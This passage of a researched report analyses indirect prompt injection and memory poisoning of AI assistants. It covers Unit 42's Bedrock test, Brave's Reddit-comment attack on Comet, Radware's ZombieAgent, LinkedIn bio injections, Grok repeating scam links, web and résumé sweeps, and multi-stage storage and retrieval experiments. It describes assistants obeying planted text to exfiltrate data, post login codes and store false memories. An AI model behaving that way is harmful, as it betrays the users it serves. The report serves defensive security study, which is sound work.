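In the ChatGPT and Gemini cases, the model that talked to the user also saved the memory. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *When AI Remembers Too Much*, which shows a memory that entered through compaction instead. Researchers Royce Lu and Jay Chen built a small travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for developers, and switched on its memory. When a session ends on this service, a language model summarises the user's goals and the assistant's actions. The assistant loads that summary into its standing instructions at the start of the next session, and developers can keep each summary for up to a year.

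In the test, a user asked the assistant to read a web guide to national parks. The page contained hidden text aimed at the model that summarises each session, and nothing unusual appeared in the chat. When the session ended, this model treated part of the page as its own instructions and saved the attacker's instruction to memory under a made-up topic. When the user returned a few days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking correctly but also sent the details to an outside server.

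The summariser had received the whole conversation, including the text of the page the assistant had fetched. Amazon's default instructions also told it never to forget any detail from the conversation. That is reasonable for the user's travel dates, but much riskier for everything on a stranger's page. The summary was also saved to memory after the chat had ended, too late to notify the user.

Amazon welcomed the research but considered the problem easy to mitigate with Bedrock Guardrails, an optional filter with a policy against prompt attacks. Lu and Chen had left this filter off. Unit 42 agrees that the platform itself was not vulnerable, and that Guardrails and an optional check on user input can mitigate the attack. It does not report testing the attack with either turned on. The test therefore shows more about how a summary can go wrong than about any assistant the public uses. Unit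 42 lists user-generated content as another possible carrier for the attack, but it tested only a page it had written.

### A Reddit comment and the Comet browser

The clearest evidence about a real social platform comes from an attack that involved no memory. In July 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a web browser with its own assistant, examined a competitor, Perplexity's Comet. Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* describes a Reddit comment with instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until readers click on it. When a user pressed the button to summarise the page, Comet followed the instructions. It found the user's email address on Perplexity's website, requested a login code, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted the address and code as a reply to the comment. An attacker could use them to take over the user's Perplexity account.

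Comet was vulnerable because it gave the model part of the page without distinguishing it from the user's request. The user did nothing after pressing the button, and the planted text was in a comment on a platform that neither the user nor the attacker controlled. Tenable's work, by contrast, used blogs that the researchers had set up. The Comet attack does not show whether planted text can enter an assistant's stored memory, because it finished within one session and Comet saved nothing that could affect a later one. Any lasting consequences of the theft would come from the stolen account.

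Perplexity acknowledged the report within two days and deployed a first fix, which Brave found incomplete a day later. A second fix appeared to work on 13 August. Brave published its account on 20 August, then added that further testing had shown the problem was still not fully fixed. In October, Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) described another prompt injection attack on Comet and again mentioned Reddit comments as a possible source of instructions. Brave competes with Perplexity and has a commercial interest in reporting its faults, but the original problem was probably real, since Perplexity acknowledged it and tried to fix it.

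### Memory demonstrations in 2026

*ZombieAgent*, published by the security company Radware in January 2026, describes another attack that changed ChatGPT's memory, this time through text planted in a file that the user shared. OpenAI had already barred ChatGPT from using memory in any chat that used a connector, and from opening addresses that an attacker had placed in a memory. Radware researcher Zvika Babo found a sequence of actions that these rules did not cover. Once the file had changed the memory, ChatGPT read an email from the attacker before answering the user. Babo reported the problem in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

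Most of Radware's work concerns stolen data, but Babo also altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give misleading medical advice. This is closer to what a false claim in a social media profile might do. The harm came through the answer, so restrictions on outgoing links would not have prevented it.

While OpenAI's rule on connectors held, ChatGPT could not read an email notification about a comment through Gmail and save a memory from it in the same chat. But OpenAI's current help page lists connected apps among the possible sources of memory, so the separation may no longer exist in that form.

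There appears to be no demonstration from 2026 in which text from a profile or comment ends up in an assistant's stored memory, though one may exist, perhaps in work on agents that take part in social networks themselves. A Princeton University blog post describes related experiments on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that can post to social media, talk to people on Discord or X and manage cryptocurrency. These agents base their decisions on user messages, saved chat history and long-term memory, and according to the post, someone who manipulates any of these can change what an agent does. The case is similar to poisoning through comments because strangers can supply text to the agent, but they do so by talking to it. A consumer assistant usually has one user and reads strangers' text only as part of a page.

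### How much a demonstration can establish

A successful demonstration shows that a path existed in one version of a product. It gives very little information about how often the attack works, because researchers publish the runs that succeeded and may have revised the planted text many times beforehand. If an attack succeeds in a share p of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

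1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack works 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is about 92%, so a researcher willing to try that many times could probably film it working.

The published counts are too incomplete to show how reliably these attacks work. Rehberger reports two or three successes with browsing but not the number of failures. Radware mentions a 100% success rate for one variant of its attack but doesn't give the number of trials. If there were only three, an attack with a true success rate of 37% would have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in all of them.

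Nassi and colleagues score the likelihood of their attacks on Gemini and rate 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. The likelihood score averages six marks from 0 to 3, for the equipment, expertise, knowledge and preparation time an attacker needs, the opportunity to attack, and how much the user has to do. An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". The marks don't include how often an attack worked when the team tried it, so the score is better understood as a measure of how easy an attack is to attempt.

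Failed attempts can also be misleading. The text on Rehberger's website stopped working in July 2024, but he then found a different version that worked. Anyone who had tested only the first version might have concluded that OpenAI had blocked the attack. Likewise, if Tenable's or Radware's tests fail when repeated today, the cause could be a lasting fix or just outdated wording.

All these demonstrations also relied on strong-signal text, so they provide no direct evidence about a bio that makes a false claim in ordinary prose.

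Even a low success rate could matter for a public comment. If 10,000 people asked their assistants to summarise a popular thread, and one attempt in 200 stored a false memory, about 50 people would be affected. A realistic estimate of the success rate requires repeated trials that count failures as well as successes. Pulipaka and colleagues ran such trials and did some manual checks on production interfaces.

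## What has been observed in public use

These demonstrations do not show that anyone outside security research uses such attacks. Evidence of real use comes from screenshots, email traffic and large web crawls. Some of it concerns social media and some concerns memory, but no published case appears to combine the two.

| Observation | Text on a social platform? | Aimed at long-term memory? | Did it work? |
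|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in LinkedIn bios | Yes | No | Yes, in at least two recruiters' messages |
| Links in a metadata field on X | Yes | No | Yes, Grok repeated them |
| Reddit posts about supplements | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Commands in comments across the web | Some of it | Not reported | Unknown |
| "Summarize with AI" links | No | Yes | Not measured |
| Hidden text in résumés | No | No | Not tested |

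### Bios that steered recruiters' software

In May 2026, a software developer who posts as tmuxvim got tired of recruitment spam and replaced the "About" text on a LinkedIn profile with a fake administrator's command. Any AI that read the profile was to address the profile's owner as "My Lord" and write in the English of the year 900. Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio* reproduces a subsequent message, written in something close to Old English, that greeted "My Lord Arthur" and pitched a company that fights financial crime.

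The message still contained the recruiter's pitch after the change of language. One reader's translation mentions a great hoard of gold from powerful friends, presumably the company's investors. The software delivered the pitch and followed the stranger's instruction in the same message, so planted text can take effect without disrupting the task.

In a similar case from 2025, Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, suspected that software was writing the messages he got from recruiters. He added a request for a flan recipe to his profile, with a bit of code around it, according to The Daily Dot's *Can’t believe this actually works* (2025). NDTV reports that a recruiter then sent him a job opportunity and a full recipe for flan.

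Both cases rest on screenshots that the profile owners posted. A recruiter could have read the bio and followed its instructions as a joke, but an automated tool seems more likely. Neither owner appears to have counted the recruiters whose messages did not follow the instructions, so the success rate is unknown. The cases suggest that some recruiting tools follow instructions in bios, but there is no evidence that the tools stored those instructions for later.

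It was also unusually easy to tell that these jokes had worked, because the recruiter's message went directly to the person who had planted the text. Someone who plants a false memory gets no reply, because the effects appear in a private conversation between the assistant and somebody else.

### A metadata field on X

X allows only text, images and video in promoted posts, not links. In September 2025, Nati Tal of the security company Guardio found that fraudsters were evading this rule by putting links in the small "From:" metadata field below a video. X apparently did not scan that field. The fraudsters then tagged Grok in a reply and asked where the video came from, and Grok answered with the link.

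Guardio found hundreds of accounts doing this within a few days, according to The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* (2025). Each account published hundreds or thousands of similar posts, typically until X suspended it. The links led to fake CAPTCHA pages and software that steals information, among other things. Tal reported the problem to X, according to ForkLog.

Grok's reply put a link that X would have blocked into a thread with millions of views, under the name of X's own assistant. The field contained no command, so a filter that looks for commands would not have caught it. For the same reason, and because Grok gave a relevant answer to the question it received, this was arguably not prompt injection.

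In this case, Grok repeated an unchecked metadata field as fact, though no memory was involved. An assistant with long-term memory might also save what it found in that field. Guardio could find the case because Grok's answers were public, whereas a private note in one user's account would leave no public trace.

### Planted text in posts and comments

Some people may already be writing Reddit posts to influence AI research tools. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) examines agents that search the web at length and write a report. After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements acknowledged that bad actors were already attempting such attacks. This is testimony, not a measurement. In the paper's own tests, about 13 words of planted text in a search-result extract could be enough for an attack to succeed.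 Three research agents cited the poisoned source in 46% to 100% of the runs in which they encountered it.

An attack like this doesn't need memory, because a post that shows up in search results can influence anyone who asks about the supplement while the post is online. For a seller who wants recommendations, such a post may be more worthwhile than trying to get one user's assistant to store something.

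*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports a broader search, covering 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. The study's reviewers confirmed 12,075 planted instructions. Site operators had written 80.6% of them, and outside contributors such as job advertisers had written 17.6%. Users had written the remaining 220 (1.8%), for example in comments on forums, blogs or social media.

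The 220 instructions planted in comments appeared on only 127 pages, about one in ten million of the addresses searched. But those pages were spread over 81 websites, 28% of all the sites where the study found planted instructions. Some of the comments may have been jokes or attempts to expose bots, since about 3,000 of the instructions in the study's full dataset served to identify AI visitors.

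Most of these comments would probably have failed against a typical assistant. In the study's 5,200 trials, 13 models summarised pages with planted instructions. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, compliance was between 0.2% and 1.1%. The difference supports the earlier concern about software that removes the boundaries between a page's parts, although the trials did not test memory.

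Google published the results of its own sweep of the public web in April 2026. The company found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and text meant to keep AI agents away, but few serious attempts to steal data. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not give the starting number, so malicious text could still be rare despite the increase.

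Google's sweep left out most of LinkedIn, Facebook and X because the crawl it used skips sites with login walls or rules against crawling. Google acknowledges that people have seen prompt injections on social media and has left them for a separate study. Both sweeps also began by searching for phrases typical of commands, so neither would have found a bio that makes a false claim in ordinary prose.

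### Links that ask assistants to remember a company

The best evidence that anyone tries to plant memories in AI assistants comes from Microsoft. Its security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. They traced the prompts to 31 companies in finance, health, legal services and other industries. The prompts were in links, typically behind a "Summarize with AI" button, not in comments or profiles.

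The prefilled prompt behind each button contains a request to summarize the page, which the user wants, and a request to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included whole passages of marketing copy. One prompt promoted a web address easily confused with that of a well-known site. All the companies were real businesses, including a security vendor. Free tools for making the buttons are available to anyone who runs a website.

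Microsoft did not measure how often these prompts worked, but it reports that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier behaviour. It staged an example with an invented productivity website. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes the resulting memory, filed under "Interests", which recorded the website as the user's preferred source for productivity advice. Because the entry presented a company's claim about itself as the user's preference, a user who found it months later might assume they had once said so.

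The count of companies also does not show how common the practice is. Microsoft gives no figure for the links it reviewed or the people who clicked on them, and it looked mainly at email, although the buttons are on web pages. Later accounts have overstated the finding. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an AI-generated entry in the intergovernmental organisation's incident monitor, gives the number of companies as over 50 and treats the harm as having already occurred, whereas Microsoft counted 31 companies and observed only attempts.

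A comment may also work less well than a link, because a link puts the planted text in the user's request q, which the assistant is supposed to obey, whereas a comment can only put it in the page d. A system that perfectly separated the user's words from the page would ignore a command in a comment, but it would still save the memory from a link if it mistook the link's prompt for the user's own.

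The web crawl also found an instruction with a similar aim in the text of the pages themselves. On 540 pages of a single website, there was an instruction for AI systems to treat the page as the authoritative source on its subject and trust no other. The writer controlled the whole page, but the instruction still had to overcome the same obstacle as one in a comment.

### Whether trust in a site could extend to its comments

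Microsoft warns that an assistant that trusts a site may also trust the comments on it. If so, a malicious prompt in a comment on a trusted site would influence the assistant more than one posted elsewhere. Nobody appears to have tested this.

For this to happen, the assistant would have to retrieve the stored judgement when it reads the site, apply it to the whole page and treat the comment differently as a result. It could easily apply the judgement too widely, because the article and its comments share a web address.

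The comment might then have more influence, but this is less certain. Schuster and colleagues found that models favour claims from sources that seem more credible, so a false statement in a comment might benefit from the site's reputation. However, their experiment tested which claims models accept, not whether they obey commands. A model trained to ignore commands in web pages should ignore them on a trusted site too. If the effect exists, it is probably stronger for plain false statements than for the malicious prompts in Microsoft's warning.

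Researchers could run a fairly simple test of how a stored memory affects an assistant's answers. They could set up two accounts on the same assistant, store a memory that a site is trustworthy in only one of them, and have both read the same comment thread from that site. They could then compare the answers over many repetitions.

The problem could be larger on a social platform. A company can moderate the comments under its own articles, but a note in an assistant's memory that a large public forum is a trusted source on health would apply to posts by millions of strangers. The companies in Microsoft's survey promoted themselves, and Microsoft mentions no attempt to plant such a note about a platform.

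### Hidden text in résumés

Nobody has published a figure for how many social media profiles contain text aimed at AI systems. The closest substitute is *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which examined 196,682 résumés from the recruiting platform hireEZ. A résumé resembles a LinkedIn profile in that people write it about themselves and software often reads it first.

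The team's detector first searches for text that a person could not see, such as tiny letters or white words on a white background. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, then classifies each hidden passage as attempted manipulation or a formatting accident. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.03%.

To check it, the team ran a second detector on part of the collection. This one compares an image of each page with the text that software extracts from it. Both detectors flagged 517 résumés, and all 100 that the team inspected by hand contained real manipulation attempts. The first detector alone flagged another 276, of which 60 in a sample of 100 were real. Its precision, the share of flagged résumés that were real cases, was therefore about

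(517 × 1.00 + 276 × 0.60) / 793 ≈ 86%

If the same precision holds for the whole collection, about 1,750 of the flagged résumés were real cases, or 0.9%.

The number of missed cases is harder to estimate. The team inspected 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both detectors had passed and found no hidden text. But finding none in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. That would mean roughly 1,800 missed résumés, about twice as many as the two detectors flagged together. Zhang and colleagues reasonably call their figure a lower bound, and the true share could be well above 1%.

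More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained only hidden keywords, such as lists of skills, or other professional content. Applying the paper's percentages to its counts gives about 140 résumés with hidden instructions, or roughly one in 1,400. Duke University's own summary, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), overstates this figure, reporting that at least 1% of the résumés contained hidden instructions.

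Hidden keywords also predate AI screening. The team found them in résumés from 2019, when applicants were presumably trying to get past ordinary keyword searches. In the study's longer-running dataset, the share of flagged résumés was between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. Kingery reports that the number of such résumés rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025, which is compatible with a falling share because the platform was receiving many more résumés.

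The preference for keywords suggests that people who want to influence software often don't use commands. Most of them chose text that would count as weak-signal in a planted memory. Detectors built for prompt injection performed poorly on it. In a test on 10,000 résumés, two detectors found only 5% and 7% of the manipulated ones. A third found 87%, but fewer than 1% of its warnings were correct.

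The 1% figure does not carry over to social media profiles. Job applicants can choose the size and colour of their text, but most platforms display bios in a standard font, so a profile owner would have to hide text in something like an image description. Applicants also expect software to screen their résumés, so they have more reason to hide text than most people writing a bio. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the hidden text changed any hiring decision or entered any system's memory.

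### Why confirmed cases may be missing

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a bio or comment poisoning an assistant's memory in ordinary use. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports the view in November 2026 that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning broadly. This is compatible with Microsoft's survey, which found only a few dozen companies experimenting with links.

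Attackers have good reasons to prefer other methods. A business that wants an assistant to remember it can put a button on its own site, and a seller who wants recommendations now can post where research agents search. A comment is less reliable than either, because the memory writer must first save it and a user must later ask a relevant question.

But delay would also hide successful attacks. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a hypothetical scenario from the security company Forcepoint in which an assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Hidden text on the page names a company as the official emergency booking provider. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends that company. The advice looks normal, and the user has no reason to connect it with a page from the previous month. A false claim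 in a comment could affect later advice in the same way.

Simulations suggest that automatic monitoring can also miss the connection between an attack and its later effects. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* reports that Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague studied 2,614 simulated attack sequences. Some attacks changed the agent's behaviour gradually, and others took effect only after a trigger. Checks that examined one step at a time could miss both kinds until the effects appeared in later interactions.

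The absence of reports is therefore only weak evidence that attacks are rare. Let k be the number of successful poisonings and d the chance that somebody notices any one of them, traces it to its source and publishes it. If these chances are independent, the probability that no case becomes public is

(1 − d)ᵏ

Nobody knows how likely a successful poisoning is to result in a published case. If the chance were one in a thousand, there would still be about a 37% chance of no published case after 1,000 successful poisonings. The absence of reports is evidence against very widespread poisoning, but it is consistent with both no victims and a few hundred.

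The companies that run the assistants are best placed to detect memory poisoning because they can search the stored memories directly. They could fairly easily find stored instructions to trust or recommend a named company. But a false note that a certain physiotherapist treats the local running clubs would look like any other useful fact, unless the system had also recorded whose profile it came from.

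## Experiments on assistants that store facts about their user

Pulipaka and colleagues tested six language models in thousands of trials in 2026. The condition closest to a social media comment was a fabricated user review at the end of a document. When the assistant wrote its own memory, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored none of the reviews' false claims about users, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stored 4.2%, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, stored 79%.

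### How the trials worked

Each trial used one of 700 pairs of a harmless document and a false claim. In 500 pairs, the claim was about the user's preferences, beliefs or circumstances, for example that the user prefers Pepsi to Coca-Cola. The paper calls these behaviour claims. In the other 200, the claim was a standing instruction for an agent, such as where to send backups. A simulated user asked an ordinary question about the document, and a language model then judged whether the assistant had stored a memory that matched the claim in meaning.

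The 700 documents came from 15 sources, including novels, patents, court cases, emails and web pages. Only 27 were tweets, and no source consisted of profiles or comment threads. A review placed after a tweet looks a little like a reply, but the published results pool all the sources. A separate figure for tweets would be imprecise anyway, because only 23 of them carried behaviour claims. With that few, a measured rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Any conclusion about social media is therefore mostly an inference from other kinds of document.

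Pulipaka and colleagues tested both the tool-based and the external-manager design. For the external manager, they used a small separate model with instructions adapted from Mem0. This model received the user's question and the assistant's answer but never the document, so it could store a planted claim only if the answer repeated it. Tenable found a similar indirect path between SearchGPT and ChatGPT's main model.

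### A fabricated review at the end of a document

The review condition is adapted from Raghav and Choong's *Agent Attacks via Memory Injection* (2026), a submission to an Apart Research sprint. Leonidas Raghav is also an author of the larger study. The sprint paper hid instructions in the HTML of pages that web agents fetched. Pulipaka and colleagues instead put the false claim in an invented user review and added the review to the document. Given its origin, the review is probably closer to strong-signal text than to an ordinary customer's complaint.

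The table gives storage rates for behaviour claims, both for the review and for text that the team optimised automatically.

| Model | Review, assistant saves | Review, separate writer | Optimised text, assistant saves | Optimised text, separate writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 64.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 2.2% | 99.4% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 99.8% | 75.0% |
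| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 3.8% | 88.6% | 54.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.8% | 2.0% | 95.0% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 79.0% | 5.4% | 96.2% | 86.4% |

When the assistant saved its own memories, three models almost never stored the claim in the review and three stored it most of the time. The six models ran under different conditions, so this result doesn't establish that OpenAI and Anthropic train more careful models. For GPT and Claude, the team reconstructed the companies' own instructions from leaked copies. The GPT instructions include rules on what the assistant may save, and Claude's include a warning that stored memories may be malicious. The leaked Gemini instructions showed no comparable memory tool, so the team added a minimal one. Kimi and DeepSeek ran on a generic setup with no safeguards. The 79% figure for DeepSeek's model therefore comes from tests in the researchers' software,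 and DeepSeek's own app might behave differently.

In a further test, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini each ran under all three companies' setups, using the optimised text. GPT-5.5 stored 100% of 50 behaviour claims under the GPT-style setup, 4% under the Claude-style one and 2% under the Gemini-style one. Claude stored 66% under the Claude-style setup and 98% under the GPT-style one. A company could therefore change its assistant's storage rate a great deal without retraining the model.

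Even so, the setup may not explain the split in the review results. The two GPT models stored very few claims from reviews under the GPT-style setup, although that setup let nearly all of the optimised text through. The published swap test did not include the review, so it cannot separate the model's effect on these results from the setup's.

A smaller test used 200 documents in 20 other languages, 188 of them BBC news articles, and left the planted review in English. This is closer to a page with comments than the main set is, since an English review at the end of a news article resembles a stranger's comment below one. The results were close to those for the main set, with both GPT models at 1%, Claude at 0%, Gemini at 62.5%, Kimi at 73.5% and DeepSeek at 77%. The mismatch between the language of the page and that of the review apparently gave little protection.

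The separate writer stored the review's claim in fewer than 6% of trials for every model, a large improvement for Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek. This is probably because an answer about a patent or a court case seldom needs to mention a user review. The low rates may not carry over to comment threads. People are most likely to show an assistant a thread to ask what others are saying, for example about a product. A good answer repeats the commenters' claims, so the separate writer receives them in the assistant's own words.

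### How far the wording matters

The optimised text raised GPT-5.5's storage rate from 4.2% to 99.8% with the same claims and documents. A low rate for one crude text is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is safe. An attacker can write anything in their own document, but a platform may limit the length and formatting of a comment. The study did not test whether the optimised text would work within those limits.

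Pulipaka and colleagues also compared 20 versions of the request, each on 30 documents. Direct requests to save something succeeded in 97.5% of trials on GPT-5.4, 95.8% on Kimi K2.6 and 24.2% on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. Versions that only hinted that the information might be useful succeeded in 8.3%, 3.3% and 0% of trials, respectively. Changing the structure around the request made little difference.

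This is the closest the study comes to testing weak-signal text, but it offers only limited reassurance about bios that make false claims in ordinary prose, because these assistants had memory tools meant for facts about the user. An agent with a standing policy to save useful information, like OpenClaw, might store a plain statement about a physiotherapist that these assistants would have ignored. Dash and colleagues found large differences of this kind between their two agents.

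The position of the text seems to matter less. In a test on six smaller open-weight models, text planted at the end of the document led to a stored memory in 263 of 750 trials (35%), and text planted at a random point did so in 238 (32%). A comment at the bottom of a page might therefore be about as likely to be stored as a sentence in the middle of a bio, if the two were otherwise alike.

When an attempt failed, most models gave the user no sign of it. GPT-5.5 explicitly refused in 2 of the 478 behaviour trials in which it wrote no memory, and in nearly all the others it answered the question without mentioning the attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 284 of 678, often telling the user that the document contained an instruction it would not follow. The false claim stays out of memory in either case, but the user learns that someone has tampered with the page only if the model explicitly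 refuses.

For assistants with a separate writer, the storage rate also depends on which model does the writing. Across the five small models tested as writers, the average rate ranged from 24% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The main trials used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so their external-manager figures may be high. The range across assistants was slightly wider. Averaged over the five writers, rates ran from 11% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the assistant to 57% with DeepSeek V4-Pro. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the choice of writer matters more than the choice of assistant.

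### Related and unrelated conversations

A stored claim has an effect only if the assistant later retrieves it and it changes an answer. To test both steps, the team mixed planted memories with harmless ones and started new conversations without the original document. To create the planted memories, it asked each model directly to save each claim and used the model's wording, or another model's version if the model refused. The team did not reuse memories from the storage trials because Claude had stored so few of the agent instructions that its sample would have been tiny.

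The tests of behaviour claims used 200 conversations of three to six turns. Half were on a topic related to the planted claim, and the team used another model to discard any that revealed the claim. The other half were based on unrelated questions that real people had asked chatbots. In the main results, a separate model selected which memories to retrieve.

| Model | Retrieval, related | Use, related | Retrieval, unrelated | Use, unrelated |
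|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 42% | 5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 54% | 6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 69% | 6% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 83% | 3% | 5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 78% | 8% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 95% | 85% | 5% | 6% |

Topic affects both stages. The use rates apply when the memory is already in the model's context, so poor retrieval does not explain the low figures on the right. Models with a false note about running shoes in context mostly left it out of a conversation about tax. Assistants that load every memory into every conversation are therefore somewhat less dangerous than they sound, at least for behaviour claims.

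Pulipaka and colleagues attribute the pattern to how closely a planted claim resembles useful background. Personalised assistants are supposed to consider a user's preferences and constraints, and a false preference on a relevant topic looks just like a true one. An assistant can act on the false preference and still appear to be doing what the user asked.

The effect on a user depends on how often the topic comes up. Let ρ be the share of later conversations that are related to a stored claim, r₁ and u₁ the retrieval and use rates for those, and r₀ and u₀ the rates for the rest. The share of conversations that the claim changes is

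ρr₁u₁ + (1 − ρ)r₀u₀

If one conversation in 50 is related, this gives about 1.9% for DeepSeek (0.02 × 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.06). Related conversations account for more than four fifths of that, even though they are rare. A false memory about knee injuries would do little until the user's knee hurt, and would then probably affect the answer.

Similarity search, as in Mem0, gave comparable results when it returned five memories from a store of 40 to 60. It found the planted claim in 90–92% of related conversations and 3–6% of unrelated ones. When it returned 15, the figure for unrelated conversations rose to 34–44%. Picking 15 memories at random from such a store would include the planted one 25–38% of the time, so the claim appeared mostly because the search had to return 15 memories even when few were relevant. Retrieving fewer memories or setting a minimum similarity would make the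 claim appear in fewer unrelated conversations.

These rates may be too high for an ordinary comment, for two reasons. The team reworded the claims to resemble questions that users might later ask, which a casual commenter would not do. The use rate also counts any trace of the claim in the conversation. On the paper's four-point scale, GPT-5.5 showed some influence in 54 conversations, all on related topics, and the influence was strong in 37 of them. Counting only strong influence lowers its use rate on related topics from 54% to 37%, and DeepSeek's from 85% to between 70% and 76%.

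A language model assigned these ratings. For behaviour claims, its agreement with human raters was 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good enough for comparing related with unrelated topics, but individual borderline cases remain in doubt.

### The 60–89% figure

According to the paper's abstract, retrieved memories caused the actions an attacker wanted in 60–89% of evaluations. This range is the use rate for agent tasks on related topics, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the low end to Gemini 3.1 Pro at the high end. The introduction gives the same range as the retrieval rate, apparently by mistake, because the retrieval rate for these tasks was 94–98%. In the ICML conference abstract, Pulipaka and colleagues give 60–89% as a share of successful injections, but that share would be the use rate multiplied by the retrieval rate, or about 56–85%.

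These versions differ only slightly, and the fact that they all leave out storage matters more. Claude carried out a retrieved instruction in 60% of related agent tasks, but it stored only 6.5% of the optimised agent instructions and none of those in reviews. When the same optimised instructions were tested through every stage, the rate for Claude on related tasks was 3%. On unrelated tasks, models acted on a planted instruction between 6% and 17% of the time once it was in context.

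### Recommendations and judgements about whom to trust

The study sorts behaviour claims into five types. The use rates below are averages over the six models and combine related and unrelated conversations, so the rates in related conversations alone were roughly twice as high.

| Type of claim | Example | Use rate |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes a product or brand | The user prefers Pepsi to Coca-Cola | 41.5% |
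| Invents a personal detail | The user has type 2 diabetes | 40.0% |
| Discredits an institution or opposing view | The user distrusts official inflation figures | 35.7% |
| Smears a competitor | The user believes a restaurant chain is unsafe | 33.8% |
| Gives the user a political belief | The user supports a flat 15% income tax | 28.0% |

Product promotion ranks highest of the types tested, and it is also what the companies in Microsoft's survey wanted. Models given a false brand preference sometimes recommended the brand without being asked for a recommendation. They often treated invented personal details, such as an illness or debt, as constraints on the whole answer, which could be more harmful than an unwanted recommendation. The ranking is uncertain because each model had only a few dozen conversations per type.

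Pulipaka and colleagues also describe commercial claims as among the easiest to store, but the support for this is modest. In the tool-based design, the published breakdown by type combines several attack texts and several defences, so it doesn't show how an unprotected assistant behaves. The breakdown for the separate writer includes no defences. In that breakdown, commercial claims had the highest storage rate for four of the six models, usually by a few percentage points. Claude stored invented personal details most often, at 9% against 6% for commercial claims.

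None of the five types is a claim that a website or account is a reliable source. The third type is the closest, since it plants distrust of an institution or a body of evidence. Its use rate of 35.7% suggests that models apply a remembered attitude to a source, but distrust of a well-known institution may behave differently from trust in an obscure account. A memory that an account is reliable could also be harder to retrieve, because it need not resemble the user's later question about, say, a sore knee, in the way that a memory of a preferred running shoe brand resembles a question about running shoes. The later conversations did not test what happens when the assistant comes across the account again.

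Some of the agent instructions do concern trust, such as those to approve outside contributions without the usual review or to pass off a message as coming from the user's management. The study groups these with other ways of spreading malicious content, and agents acted on instructions in this group in 27–47% of tests, depending on the model. One setting in the group, an assistant for social media and brand management, had the lowest use rate of any setting in the study, with 5 successes in 54 tests. But those tests covered only nine planted instructions, and the assistant managed a brand's communications, so the result is weak evidence about an assistant that reads a stranger's comment for a consumer.

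### From a review to a changed answer

Multiplying the three stages gives an estimate for the review condition, which the paper does not calculate. For a behaviour claim and a later conversation on a related topic, with the assistant writing its own memory, the results for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are

0.042 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 2%

0.79 × 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 64%

This assumes that a stored claim from a review is retrieved and influences answers as often as the claims in the later-stage tests. The assumption is reasonable because only the stored wording remains by then. It could fail if the claims that get stored from reviews are unusual, for example if they are the blandest ones.

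For optimised text, the team followed the same claims from storage to use in five of the models and measured how many succeeded at every stage. As a partial check, the table compares those measurements with the results of multiplying the separate rates.

| Model | Review, estimated | Optimised text, estimated | Optimised text, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 40% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 39% | 41% |
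| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 50% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 66% | 74% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 45% | 67% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 64% | 78% | Not reported |

The estimates are 2 to 12 points too low, partly because models tended to store claims they would also use. Claude used 82.5% of the claims it had stored and then retrieved, compared with 69% of the full set. If reviews follow the same pattern, their true figures would be slightly higher than estimated. On unrelated topics, optimised text succeeded at every stage at most 1% of the time.

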